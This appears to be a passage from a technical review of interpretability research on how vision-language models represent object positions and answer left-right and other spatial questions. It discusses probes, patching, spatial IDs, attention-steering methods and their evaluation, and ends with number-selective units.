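The two-dimensional code improved the VSR score with every encoder, but only by 1 to 4 points. VSR asks whether a statement about an image is true, so guessing would score about 50%. The code lowered counting scores in all four cases and CV-Bench scores in three. AIMv2 improved counting substantially. It did not beat CLIP on CV-Bench, although the paper's text reports that it scored best.

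*Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), the workshop version of the study, is more cautious. It concludes that two-dimensional codes do not solve the problem by themselves, and notes that the low image resolution, 256 by 256 pixels, may have affected the results. The two versions also disagree about where the new code is added. The earlier version places it in the encoder's attention, while the workshop version places it in the attention that combines image and text. Given the mirroring results, these two placements could have very different effects.

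Liu and colleagues separated two functions of the language model's coordinates, which affect attention between image tokens as well as attention from text to image. A single set of coordinates cannot control these independently. For a text token *x* and two patches *a* and *b*,

R(p_b − p_a) = R(p_a − p_x)ᵀ R(p_b − p_x)

If the text token has the same rotation relative to every patch, the two factors on the right cancel, and the patches have no rotation relative to one another. The researchers therefore treated attention between image tokens separately from attention between text and image, using real coordinates in one and identical coordinates for all patches in the other. Real coordinates helped models locate objects precisely when used between image tokens, but added little between text and image and sometimes lowered accuracy. So the language model's coordinates can be useful for fine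 localization even if they have almost no effect on left-right answers.

A model's spatial answers can improve without a better encoder. SpatialLadder is Qwen2.5-VL-3B with additional training on spatial tasks. When Cui, Yang and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder, they recovered its entire gain on CV-Bench's spatial questions. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model scored 4.1 points below the original model, perhaps because the two parts no longer matched. The training seems to have improved how the language model uses position information that the encoder already supplied.

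## How a model answers "left or right?"

Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a cat, and a VLM has to answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" The model needs the positions of both animals and has to keep track of which one the question is about, because "Is the cat to the left or right of the dog?" has the opposite answer. All of this information must reach the vector at the final token.

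### Order in the image tokens

Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested whether the image tokens encode each object's position. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or a column, and the model must complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". They trained a linear probe on the squares' tokens, taken just after the projector, to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. After training on 90 images, the probe was nearly perfect on 30 new ones.

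When applied to the rest of the image, the same probe also labelled the blank background above and below the left square as "left". Its predictions formed vertical strips, one for each square. Squares in a column produced horizontal strips, and squares on a diagonal produced diagonal ones.

The strips probably come from the encoder's position code. In Gemma-3-4B, which uses learned position vectors, the strips exist before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses a rotary code, a probe performs at chance on the encoder's input but reaches 91% accuracy by layer 5 and 100% by layer 10.

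The tokens contain both an object's location in the picture and its position relative to the other objects. To separate the two, the researchers shifted the row of squares so that the same location held the rightmost square in some pictures and the leftmost in others. A probe trained on both layouts classified about 99% of the squares' tokens correctly in the encoder's middle layers, which it could not have done from location alone. But a probe trained on only one layout did badly on the other, so that probe must have relied partly on location.

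To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues exchanged strips between pictures. Suppose one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second shows blue, green and red. The researchers replaced the red square's strip in the first picture with the red square's strip from the second, and did the same for blue. The colours kept their places in the token sequence, but the red strip's vectors now indicated "right" and the blue strip's indicated "left". Qwen2-VL-7B then answered "blue" instead of "red" when asked which colour was to the left of green. The exchange worked on the tokens entering the language model and in its layers up to layer 24 of 28. Exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

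Part of this difference may come from the number of tokens changed. In Qwen2-VL's grid of 12 by 12 tokens, a square covers 4 tokens, while a strip four columns wide can cover 48. The strips also include the squares, so the experiment doesn't show that the background alone would be enough. If only the squares change, the background still indicates the old order, which later layers could copy back to the squares. This might explain why the key swap by Assouel and colleagues worked on the objects' tokens alone, since it covered the last eight layers and left no later layer to restore the old order.

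In other models, the information seems to extend beyond the strips. In the test with swapped objects described earlier, Song and colleagues also replaced only the tokens of the two objects and their strips. This reversed far fewer answers, averaged over layers:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B (%) | InternVL3.5-8B (%) | Pixtral-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 63 | 69 | 51 |
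| Both objects and their strips | 34 | 12 | 5 |

### Order that the language model adds

The language model can also work out some of the order itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's contribution by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B, still above the 33% expected from guessing.

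After this removal, swapping the squares' tokens alone did change the answers, but only in the middle layers (roughly 11 to 20 in Qwen2-VL-7B). The language model had apparently built its own record of the squares' order on those tokens. This record reflected almost only their order, not their absolute positions.

The removal is more complete in Qwen2-VL than in Gemma. An empty picture, like a uniform grey image, gives Qwen2-VL's image tokens no position information, so the language model must have used its own coordinates or the token sequence. Gemma's background tokens probably kept some position information.

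Pixtral-12B seems to rely mainly on the language model. Exchanging strips affected its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which exchanging squares worked after the removal. Cui and colleagues suggest that this explains why Pixtral scored only 55% on the squares. But Pixtral answered every relation question correctly in Song and colleagues' similar scenes, so the low score may instead reflect the colour task or the small pictures, which were 240 pixels wide.

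### Strengthening the order signal

If weak order information causes errors on photographs, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on 440 left-right and above-below questions from COCO-spatial. They added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to every image token:

xₜ ← xₜ + α · probe

An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in either order, so guessing would score 25%. Gemma-3-4B was right on 53% of the questions and Qwen2-VL-2B on 60%. The headline result is that the change corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. However, the researchers chose the best α separately for each question, which requires knowing the answer. The gains are smaller with a fixed α, especially one chosen on different questions:

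| How α was chosen | Gemma: probe (%) | Gemma: random (%) | Qwen: probe (%) | Qwen: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 40.2 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 13.1 |
| Best single value | 26.8 | 7.7 | 42.6 | 13.1 |
| Single value chosen on other questions | 24.2 | 11.3 | 34.6 | 17.3 |

These figures also leave out correct answers that the change made wrong. When Cui and colleagues applied α = 6 to all 440 questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the change made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

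It is unclear why the method works. The formula adds the same vector to every image token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right stays the same. The change may make the language model more responsive to position without making the positions themselves more distinct. The directions are also not specific to one axis. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained on left and right corrected 33% of the above-below errors, nearly as many as a probe trained on above and below (35%).

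### How a word acquires a place

In the squares experiment, the model has to name a colour. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied questions like the one about the dog and the cat. They ran a model on a photograph and its mirror image, then copied vectors from the mirrored run into the original one, one layer at a time.

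Copying the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but not in late ones, while copying the question's tokens changed it in late layers but not in early ones. Copying only the words for the two objects affected the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that the model copies each animal's position from the image into the word "dog" or "cat", then works out the relation from those words.

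To isolate the place, the researchers put an object in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. Let φ(o; i, j) be the vector at the word for object *o*, in a given layer, when the object is in column *i* and row *j*. Averaging over the grid leaves what the word's vector has in common wherever the object is:

φ̄(o) = (1/16) Σᵢⱼ φ(o; i, j)

Subtracting this average leaves the part that varies with the place:

Δ(o; i, j) = φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o)

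The spatial ID for a cell, Δ(i, j), is the average of Δ(o; i, j) over many objects. Kang and colleagues computed these IDs for 11 models from rendered objects on random backgrounds. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs form a rough grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. The question "Is there an x or y in the image?" produces similar IDs, so words carry location information even when the question doesn't ask for it.

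A simplified calculation shows why attention would write position into a word. Suppose the vector of patch *p* is the sum of its content *s* and a position term:

xₚ = s + Pψ(p)

Here ψ(p) encodes the patch's row and column, and the matrix *P* converts this code into the model's vector space. If the word "dog", with vector *r*, attends only to the patch on the dog, its vector becomes

r + W_O W_V xₚ = r + W_O W_V s + W_O W_V Pψ(p)

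where W_V produces the attention value and W_O maps it back into the residual stream. Only the last term depends on where the dog is. Subtracting the average over the grid removes the other two:

Δ(p) = W_O W_V P [ψ(p) − ψ̄]

The result doesn't depend on the dog's appearance, so a cat in the same place would get the same spatial ID.

Kang and colleagues regard the split into content and position as nearly certain in any model with a position code, but it is less certain with a rotary code. The probes on Qwen2-VL did detect linearly readable positions within a few layers. Kang and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the encoders' position codes to the spatial IDs. With three dimensions, the map explained 85 to 90% of the variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is consistent with the calculation, although other smooth codes for the same small grid might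 explain about as much.

### Changing the place stored in a word

If the model uses spatial IDs, adding the right-side ID to "dog" and subtracting the left-side ID should move its answer towards "right". On COCO-spatial, this kind of steering reversed the model's preference between the two answers in a median of about 64% of cases across the 11 models. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%.

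Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector. An intervention this strong is probably why even random vectors reversed so many answers. They also reported the three layers with the greatest effect. The random control supports a specific effect of the IDs, but the 64% doesn't measure how much the model relies on them in normal use.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding spatial IDs to the object words reversed 72% of the answers, while adding the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. In a LLaVA model of the same size, the figures were 46% and 26%. Song and colleagues tested scenes of coloured shapes and found that exchanging the places stored in the two object words reversed 75 to 94% of the answers at the best layer, depending on the model. Control directions had much weaker effects.

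Spatial IDs affect other spatial answers too. Moving an object's ID away from the other object made "far" more likely relative to "near". Moving it to a position between two other objects made the model more likely to answer that the object was between them. Kang and colleagues also used the IDs in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on artificial images, with an added loss that pulled the words' spatial IDs towards the correct ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on COCO-spatial from 77% to 91% with the added loss, and to 85% without it.

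The grid of IDs has only two dimensions, so it is unclear how a model represents depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an object's ID upwards favoured "above" over "below", as expected, but it also favoured "front" over "behind". The model apparently uses the same direction for height and depth. The shift towards "front" is surprising, because VLMs tend to judge higher objects as farther away. Kang and colleagues also describe the word vectors inconsistently. Their text puts "above" close to "behind", but a figure caption puts it close to "front". The experiment is therefore evidence that the model confuses height with depth, but it remains uncertain whether the model associates "above" with "front" or "behind".

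### Two routes to the final token

The two studies seem to disagree about where the model gets its answer. Cui and colleagues found that the image tokens matter until late in the network, but Kang and colleagues found that the question's words take over in the middle layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the task.

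They distinguish a direct route, in which the final token reads from the image tokens, from a text-mediated route, in which the question's tokens first collect the information and the final token reads it from them. To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses, they took two images with different answers to the same question. They replaced the question's vectors in every layer of the first run with those from the second, and left the image tokens and the final token unchanged. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens another. The table shows how often the model gave the answer supported by the question's tokens.

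| Question | Drawn shapes (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0 | 3 |
| Where is the object in the image? | 0 | 90 |
| Where is one object in relation to another? | 98 | 91 |

For relations, the larger Qwen3-VL models behaved similarly. The 8-billion-parameter version followed the question's tokens in 80% of cases with drawn shapes and 99% with photographs, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 100% and 99%. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B also used the text-mediated route for relations, but the effects were weaker.

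The squares task resembles the first row of the table, because its answer is a property of an object. When Cui and colleagues patched the final token in Qwen2-VL-7B, the patch had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22 it transferred the place of the queried square, and from layer 23 it transferred the colour. The final token thus first determines a place and then fetches the colour from the image through the feature retrieval heads. All five models showed the same three phases.

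The wording of the questions may explain why the routes differ. In "the square to the left of the green square", no word identifies the square whose colour the model needs. The model has to work out that square's position before it can look up the colour, and by then it may be simplest to fetch the colour directly from the image. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both animals, so the model can store each animal's position at the word for that animal as soon as it processes the word. At the final token, it can then compare the two positions without searching the image.

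Two results fit this explanation. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question, Qwen3-VL-4B shifted towards the text-mediated route for recognising objects. Rewording the question without listing the answers did not cause this shift. Kang and colleagues also tested questions that named colours, using pairs of images with the same objects in the same places but in different colours. Copying the vectors of the colour words changed the answer, but copying the vector of the object's word did not. The colour words' vectors apparently contained information about where each colour was. A model can therefore use the text-mediated route for colours if the question includes words whose vectors can hold that information.

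The photographs in the second row need another explanation, because "Where is the dog in the image?" names one object in both settings. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model first has to find the right object among the distracting ones in a photograph, a step that a single shape on a white background doesn't require.

Models can also switch routes when an experiment blocks the usual one. Blocking the final token's attention to the image had little effect on Qwen3-VL-4B in any task, even object recognition, where it normally takes the direct route. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered accuracy on relations by 35 points with photographs but only 10.5 points with drawn shapes. When the researchers replaced the image with noise and inserted the question's vectors from a normal run, the model still chose the right answer at least 82% of the time.

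Removing information can therefore reveal a backup mechanism instead of the one a model normally uses. Cui and colleagues found this order in the language model after removing the encoder's signal, so in most of their models the result shows what the language model can do, not how much it contributes when the signal is intact.

### Which object is the question about?

Spatial IDs give the places of the dog and the cat, but the places alone don't determine the answer. In "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the dog is the target, whose position the model has to judge, and the cat is the reference. Song and colleagues describe the comparison with a score

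m = (h_target − h_reference) · v

where *h* is the vector at each object's word after subtracting the average for that kind of object, and *v* is the direction from left to right. If the dog has a value of −1 along *v* and the cat has +1, the score is −1 − 1 = −2, which means "left". In the reversed question, the cat is the target and the score is 1 − (−1) = 2, which means "right". The sign of this score predicted the correct relation well in all three models that the researchers examined.

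The score depends on which word is the target, and models don't always identify it correctly. On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 89% of single questions correctly but gave the right answer to both a question and its reversal in only 81% of pairs. For example, when Cui and colleagues told Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step and asked where a bird was relative to a giraffe, it correctly wrote that the giraffe was above the bird but then answered "above" instead of "below".

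Reversing the question leaves the image tokens unchanged, so the model must represent the objects' roles at the question tokens or later. Song and colleagues confirmed this by patching the vectors at both object words from a run with the original question into a run with the reversed question, which usually changed the answer back.

They then looked for a direction that encodes whether an object is the target or the reference. For each object, they took its word's vector when the object was the target, subtracted the vector when it was the reference, and averaged the differences. The target usually comes first in such questions, so the result could have reflected word order instead of role. They therefore also used questions such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?", in which the reference comes first, and averaged over both forms.

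The direction was similar across objects. Subtracting it from the target's word and adding it to the reference's word made the correct answer less likely, more so than random directions of the same length did. The opposite change, which strengthens each object's role, slightly improved consistency on photographs, although the researchers estimated the direction, layer and strength on drawn shapes only. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model answered both the question and its reversal correctly, before and after steering.

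| Model | What'sUp, subset A | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6 → 73.9 | 87.7 → 91.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1 → 96.6 | 93.9 → 94.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1 → 72.3 | 81.4 → 83.6 |

These gains show that the roles affect answers to ordinary questions. The gains are small, so either weak role information causes only a few of the errors or this direction captures only part of that information. The gains were often larger when text described the scene instead of an image. On COCO-spatial, for example, the language model underlying InternVL3.5 improved from 49.2% to 62.4%.

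### One chain with some uncertain links

Most of these findings describe different parts of one process. The encoder gives the image tokens their positions. In its early and middle layers, the language model stores the animals' positions at the words "dog" and "cat". It then compares them according to their roles and passes the result to the final token. The mirrored position code supports the first step, and Song and colleagues connected the next two by showing that changing the image tokens alters both the positions stored at the words and the answer. But Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that their study did not test the whole process. One test would be to mirror the encoder's code and then restore the original spatial IDs at the two words, which should restore the original answer.

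The accounts still conflict on how a word gets its object's position. In Kang and colleagues' calculation, the word "dog" gets it only from the patch on the dog. If so, replacing the object's tokens should be enough to change the position stored in the word. But in Song and colleagues' patching tests, the objects' tokens had a weaker effect than the strips, which had a weaker effect than the whole image. The words may also get position information from the background, or the background may restore the old position to the object's tokens before it reaches the words.

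A small number of attention heads in the language model seem to do much of the computation behind the answer. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) copied the output of one head at a time between images with the objects swapped, using Gemma3-4B, Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. In the language models, about 1% of the heads drove the answers. No single head in the vision encoders had a noticeable effect, which fits with a position signal spread over many tokens.

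Their way of strengthening the signal in these heads avoids the problem with adding the same vector everywhere. They change a head's output *h* to

h + α [(h − μ) · v] v

where μ is the head's average output and *v* is the direction that separates opposite answers, such as left and right. An output that leans left moves further left, and one that leans right moves further right. This raised average accuracy on relations by 7.9 points in Gemma3, 6.5 in Ministral3 and 1.4 in InternVL3.5. It can only strengthen what a head already represents, so it should help when the signal is correct but weak, not when it points the wrong way.

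The later steps differ between models. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, steered spatial IDs in ten models as they chose which quarter of a photograph contained an object. Steering at the object's word had almost no effect in the earliest layers and worked best in the middle ones. In InternVL3-8B, the same direction later became effective at the final token, as the chain predicts. In the Gemma 3 models and Janus-Pro-7B, it did not clearly become effective there. These models may pass the result on in a different form, which the test could have missed because it reused the direction measured at the object's word.

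Wang and Xu also report that the instruction "Let's think step by step" removed nearly all of the effect of steering the object's word in eight of the ten models. This is weaker evidence of a blocked route than it seems, because they measured the scores of the answer letters at the first token the model would write, and a model that reasons first doesn't choose a letter there. When they measured three of the models just before the answer, steering the object's word again favoured the intended letter.

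## Misdirected attention as an explanation of spatial errors

To judge where a dog is relative to a cat, the language model has to use attention to retrieve information about both animals from the image tokens. It could therefore misjudge the relation because it attends too little to the image, or to the wrong part of it. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the main case for this explanation. They studied LLaVA-1.5 on What'sUp, where subset A shows a small object next to a piece of furniture and subset B shows two small objects.

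### Where LLaVA-1.5 attends

Image tokens made up almost 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention from the first answer token, averaged over heads and questions. This shortage does not seem to have caused the errors. When Chen and colleagues increased attention to the image by multiplying the weights of all image tokens by up to 2, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on subset A and from 73.1% to 70.9% on subset B.

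They then used an object detector to draw boxes around the objects named in the question, and measured how closely the attention map matched the boxes. To test whether this overlap predicts correct answers, they used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that overlap does not predict correctness. On subset A, the AUROC was 0.52 in layer 1 and above 0.9 from layer 15 to layer 26, with a peak of 0.95 in layer 17. It fell to 0.77 in layer 32, the last layer.

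The overlap was much less predictive on some other image sets, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to mistakes by the object detector. The type of spatial relation may also confound the result on subset A. LLaVA-1.5 is better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under", and a cup under a table produces different boxes from a cup beside one. Correct and incorrect answers could therefore differ in overlap because they come from pictures of different relations. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within a single relation would remove this confound.

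### Sharpening and flattening attention

Chen and colleagues' remedy, AdaptVis, changes the attention scores *A* from the last prompt token *n* to each token *j*, before the softmax turns them into weights:

A′ₙⱼ = αAₙⱼ if *j* is an image token, and A′ₙⱼ = Aₙⱼ otherwise

α = α₁ if C < β, and α = α₂ if C > β

Here *C* is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and β is a threshold. When *C* is below β, an α₁ below 1 flattens the attention, spreading it over more of the image, and when *C* is above β, an α₂ above 1 sharpens it. The same α applies to every head and layer.

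Suppose the last token's attention scores are 2 for a patch on a cup, 1 for a patch on a table, 0 for a patch of wall and 3 for a single text token. The table shows how α affects the split of attention among the image patches and the image's total share. The last column repeats the calculation with 3 subtracted from every score, which does not change ordinary attention.

| α | Cup, share of image (%) | Table, share of image (%) | Wall, share of image (%) | Image, share of total (%) | Image, share of total, scores lowered by 3 (%) |
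|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 31 | 19 | 21 | 54 |
| 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 87 | 12 | 2 | 76 | 14 |

So scaling also changes how much attention the image gets, and whether it gets more or less depends on the raw scores. An improvement under AdaptVis could come from either effect.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, with a single α for all questions and with the confidence rule. The COCO and Visual Genome sets contain everyday photographs and questions about one or two objects.

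| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Single α | AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | Single α | AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, subset A | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| What'sUp, subset B | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| COCO, one object | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
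| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| VSR | 62.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 62.7 |

The headline 50-point gain is for LLaVA-1.6 on subset A, where a single α already gives 48.8 points. The confidence rule matters mainly for LLaVA-1.5 on the two What'sUp subsets. On everyday photographs, AdaptVis adds 0.6 to 9.9 points.

These gains also depend on tuning. The researchers chose α₁, α₂ and β separately for each image set, using a fifth of its questions. When they used one setting for four of the sets, LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.4 points on subset B and about 1 point on the COCO sets, but its 24.6-point gain on subset A disappeared.

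AdaptVis could also work by changing how readily the model gives each answer word, rather than by directing its attention better. Flattening attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on relations where its confidence was low, such as "on" and "under", while sharpening attention raised it on "left" and "right", and either explanation fits this pattern. Without AdaptVis, neither model got all four relations right for any set of objects in subset A. If the models rarely answered "on" or "under", that could account for many of the errors.

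### Attention weight and influence

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the value it retrieves may be small or go unused in later layers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared weight with effect in ten VLMs that had to name the main object in a photograph. They repeatedly cut off random groups of heads from the image and fitted a linear model to the score of the correct answer:

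π̂(x) = xᵀθ + b

Each entry of *x* is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is cut off, so θ estimates each head's contribution. The model explained at least 77% of the variation on average. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, for example, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

For individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, attention weight and contribution had a correlation of 0.70. If this carries over to spatial questions, an attention map is a rough guide to which patches matter, as Chen and colleagues assume, but the 10% share is a poor measure of how much the model uses the image.

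The share of attention on the image is also a poor measure because the last token doesn't need to attend to the image directly. For questions about relations, Salazar and colleagues found that the words of the question collect most of the information and pass it on. Written reasoning can also carry this information. Zhang found that the answer's attention to the image fell by 35 to 46% when models reasoned first, but meaningless filler text caused it to fall by 27 to 33%. Switching off the 5% of heads with the most attention from the answer to the image changed none of the answers given after reasoning.

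Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, question whether the important tokens lie on the object. They blurred images or added noise, restored one vision-encoder token at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned. Across 100 images, the correlation between a token's effect in CLIP and its overlap with the target object was only 0.06. In six larger models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

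However, their measure of overlap makes a low correlation likely. It divides the area that a patch shares with the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of an influential token with little overlap scores 0.049, so that token could lie on the target. Cui and colleagues provide better evidence that relevant information lies off the objects. They found order information in background tokens and corrected errors by amplifying it. A model that attends to the background may be using this information.

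### Wrong answers with attention on the right objects

Several studies have found errors that misplaced attention can't easily explain. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that when models chose a wrong option, they attended to the correct one about as much. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the answer is wrong. By contrast, *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) links errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B to attention that stays spread out in complex photographs. None of these results is specifically about relations between objects.

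Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, tested the explanation on spatial questions. They rendered pairs of objects and varied the list of possible answers. A model might answer correctly when the options were "left" and "right", in either order, but choose "behind" in all six orders when that option was added. They selected 55 such combinations of model, image set and options from seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In each combination, accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 points with the third.

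The extra option hardly changed the models' attention maps, which had an average correlation of 0.978 between the two versions of a question. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe at the final token still identified the true relation 99.8% of the time, compared with 13.7% when the image was blank. Adding an irrelevant option such as "violin" lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average, while adding the spatial word lowered it by 97.8 points, so the word's meaning mattered. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 residual-stream values at the added word in layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to above 80%. These errors therefore come from how the language model handles the answer options.

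Ma and colleagues then trained only the language models, using images of a single pyramid and torus. On the selected cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2% to 92%, where a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order. On What'sUp's subset B, accuracy with four options rose by up to 68 points. As with AdaptVis, the gain alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because training the language model can also change where it attends.

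The 55 cases can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose questions where the model had already shown it could detect the relation. Still, Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 four spatial words to choose from, and Ma and colleagues found that the same model does very badly with four options. Some of the errors that Chen and colleagues attribute to attention may therefore come from the answer words.

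### Whether a model has to locate the objects

If attention on the objects matters because it gives the model their locations, a model that can't locate an object should also misjudge its spatial relations. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) examined how three models produce the coordinates of a box around an object, using 2,248 objects in COCO photographs. Replacing an object's image tokens with an average vector lowered the score for correct boxes from 35% to 6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 47% to 7% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 73% to 11% in InternVL3.5-8B.

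The models seem to draw the box around whatever area contains tokens from the object. When the researchers copied some of these tokens into the surrounding patches, the boxes grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object made almost no difference in the LLaVA models but cut InternVL's score from 73% to 38%. Shuffling all the image tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score to 2%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, similar shuffling barely affected this model's answers to general and spatial questions, so drawing a box must depend on token order in a way that answering those questions doesn't.

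To find the heads responsible, Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object from each of 50 photographs and filled in the background. They then copied one head's output at a time from the original photograph into the run on the edited one, and calculated

MF = (P_edited − P_patched) / (P_edited − P_original)

*P* is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is higher when that answer is less probable. A head that restores everything the edit removed has an MF of 1. Most heads scored close to zero, and the few that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. These were mostly different from the heads for recognising the object, but switching off the recognition heads also made the boxes much worse. The models therefore seem to identify an object before working out its extent.

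In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to spatial relations, using 614 What'sUp images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 25% of the four-option questions correctly, which is chance level, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 40% correctly, so the main evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They replaced the image tokens of the target or the reference and, as a control, replaced the same number of random tokens.

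| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Target box (%) | Reference box (%) | Relation (%) | Relation, random tokens replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 | – |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 95.1 |

The model could still judge the relation when it could no longer draw an accurate box around one of the objects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the rough layout but not exact boundaries. The border results fit this conclusion, since the surrounding tokens also contain information about an object's position.

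But each of these tests removed only one object. What'sUp's pictures show two objects in a few standard arrangements, so if the reference is on the right, the target is probably on the left. The model could have inferred the answer from the remaining object. Blocking attention to object tokens in every layer reduced relation accuracy more than blocking random tokens did, so the model needs information from the objects' locations, even if it can do without an accurate box.

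Locating objects and judging relations also rely on mostly different heads. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared three in LLaVA-1.5-13B and two in each of the other models. Of the top 50 for each task in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they shared three, about the overlap expected if both sets were picked at random from the model's 784 heads. But switching off the heads for locating objects also made relation judgements much worse, so the tasks are not fully separate. They probably share some earlier information about the objects.

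### How much of the explanation survives

Chen and colleagues' own test counts against the claim that models attend to the image too little. The evidence that they attend to the wrong places is stronger, but it is only correlational and comes mainly from LLaVA-1.5 on one set of pictures. Misdirected attention can't be the general explanation of spatial errors, because Ma and colleagues found failures in which attention and the internal record of the relation were both intact. A model also doesn't need to attend to an object precisely enough to draw its outline.

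Attention in particular heads can still cause errors. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that switching off a few heads specialised in spatial tasks lowers accuracy and strengthening them raises it. Haputhanthri and colleagues made Molmo-7B point to a different object by replacing its attention pattern. A similar replacement would test Chen and colleagues' explanation directly. On relation questions that the model gets wrong, researchers would shift its attention onto the two named objects without changing the image's total share, then check whether this corrects the answer more often than an equally large random change does.

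## Number-selective units in vision networks

People and many animals can estimate how many items they see without counting or knowing any number words. Psychologists call the number of items in a scene its numerosity, which is distinct from the items' size, density or total area. If vision networks can also estimate numerosity, a VLM's vision encoder could give the language model a rough number, so the language model wouldn't have to count the objects one by one.

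Much of the research looks for single units that respond to a particular number. Such units could support three claims, which need different evidence: that a unit is tuned to number, that number can be decoded from the network, and that the network uses it.

The search began with animals. Humans, monkeys and crows all have neurons with a preferred number, according to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020). A neuron that prefers 4 responds most to four dots and progressively less to smaller and larger numbers. A graph of its response against number is its tuning curve, and a simple model of the curve is

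r(n) = exp[−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²]

where *p* is the preferred number and σ sets the width. The response depends only on the ratio *n*/*p*, so a neuron that prefers 4 responds to 8 dots as strongly as one that prefers 16 responds to 32. On an ordinary number scale, the curve therefore widens as the preferred number grows. This matches the Weber–Fechner law, under which the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio.

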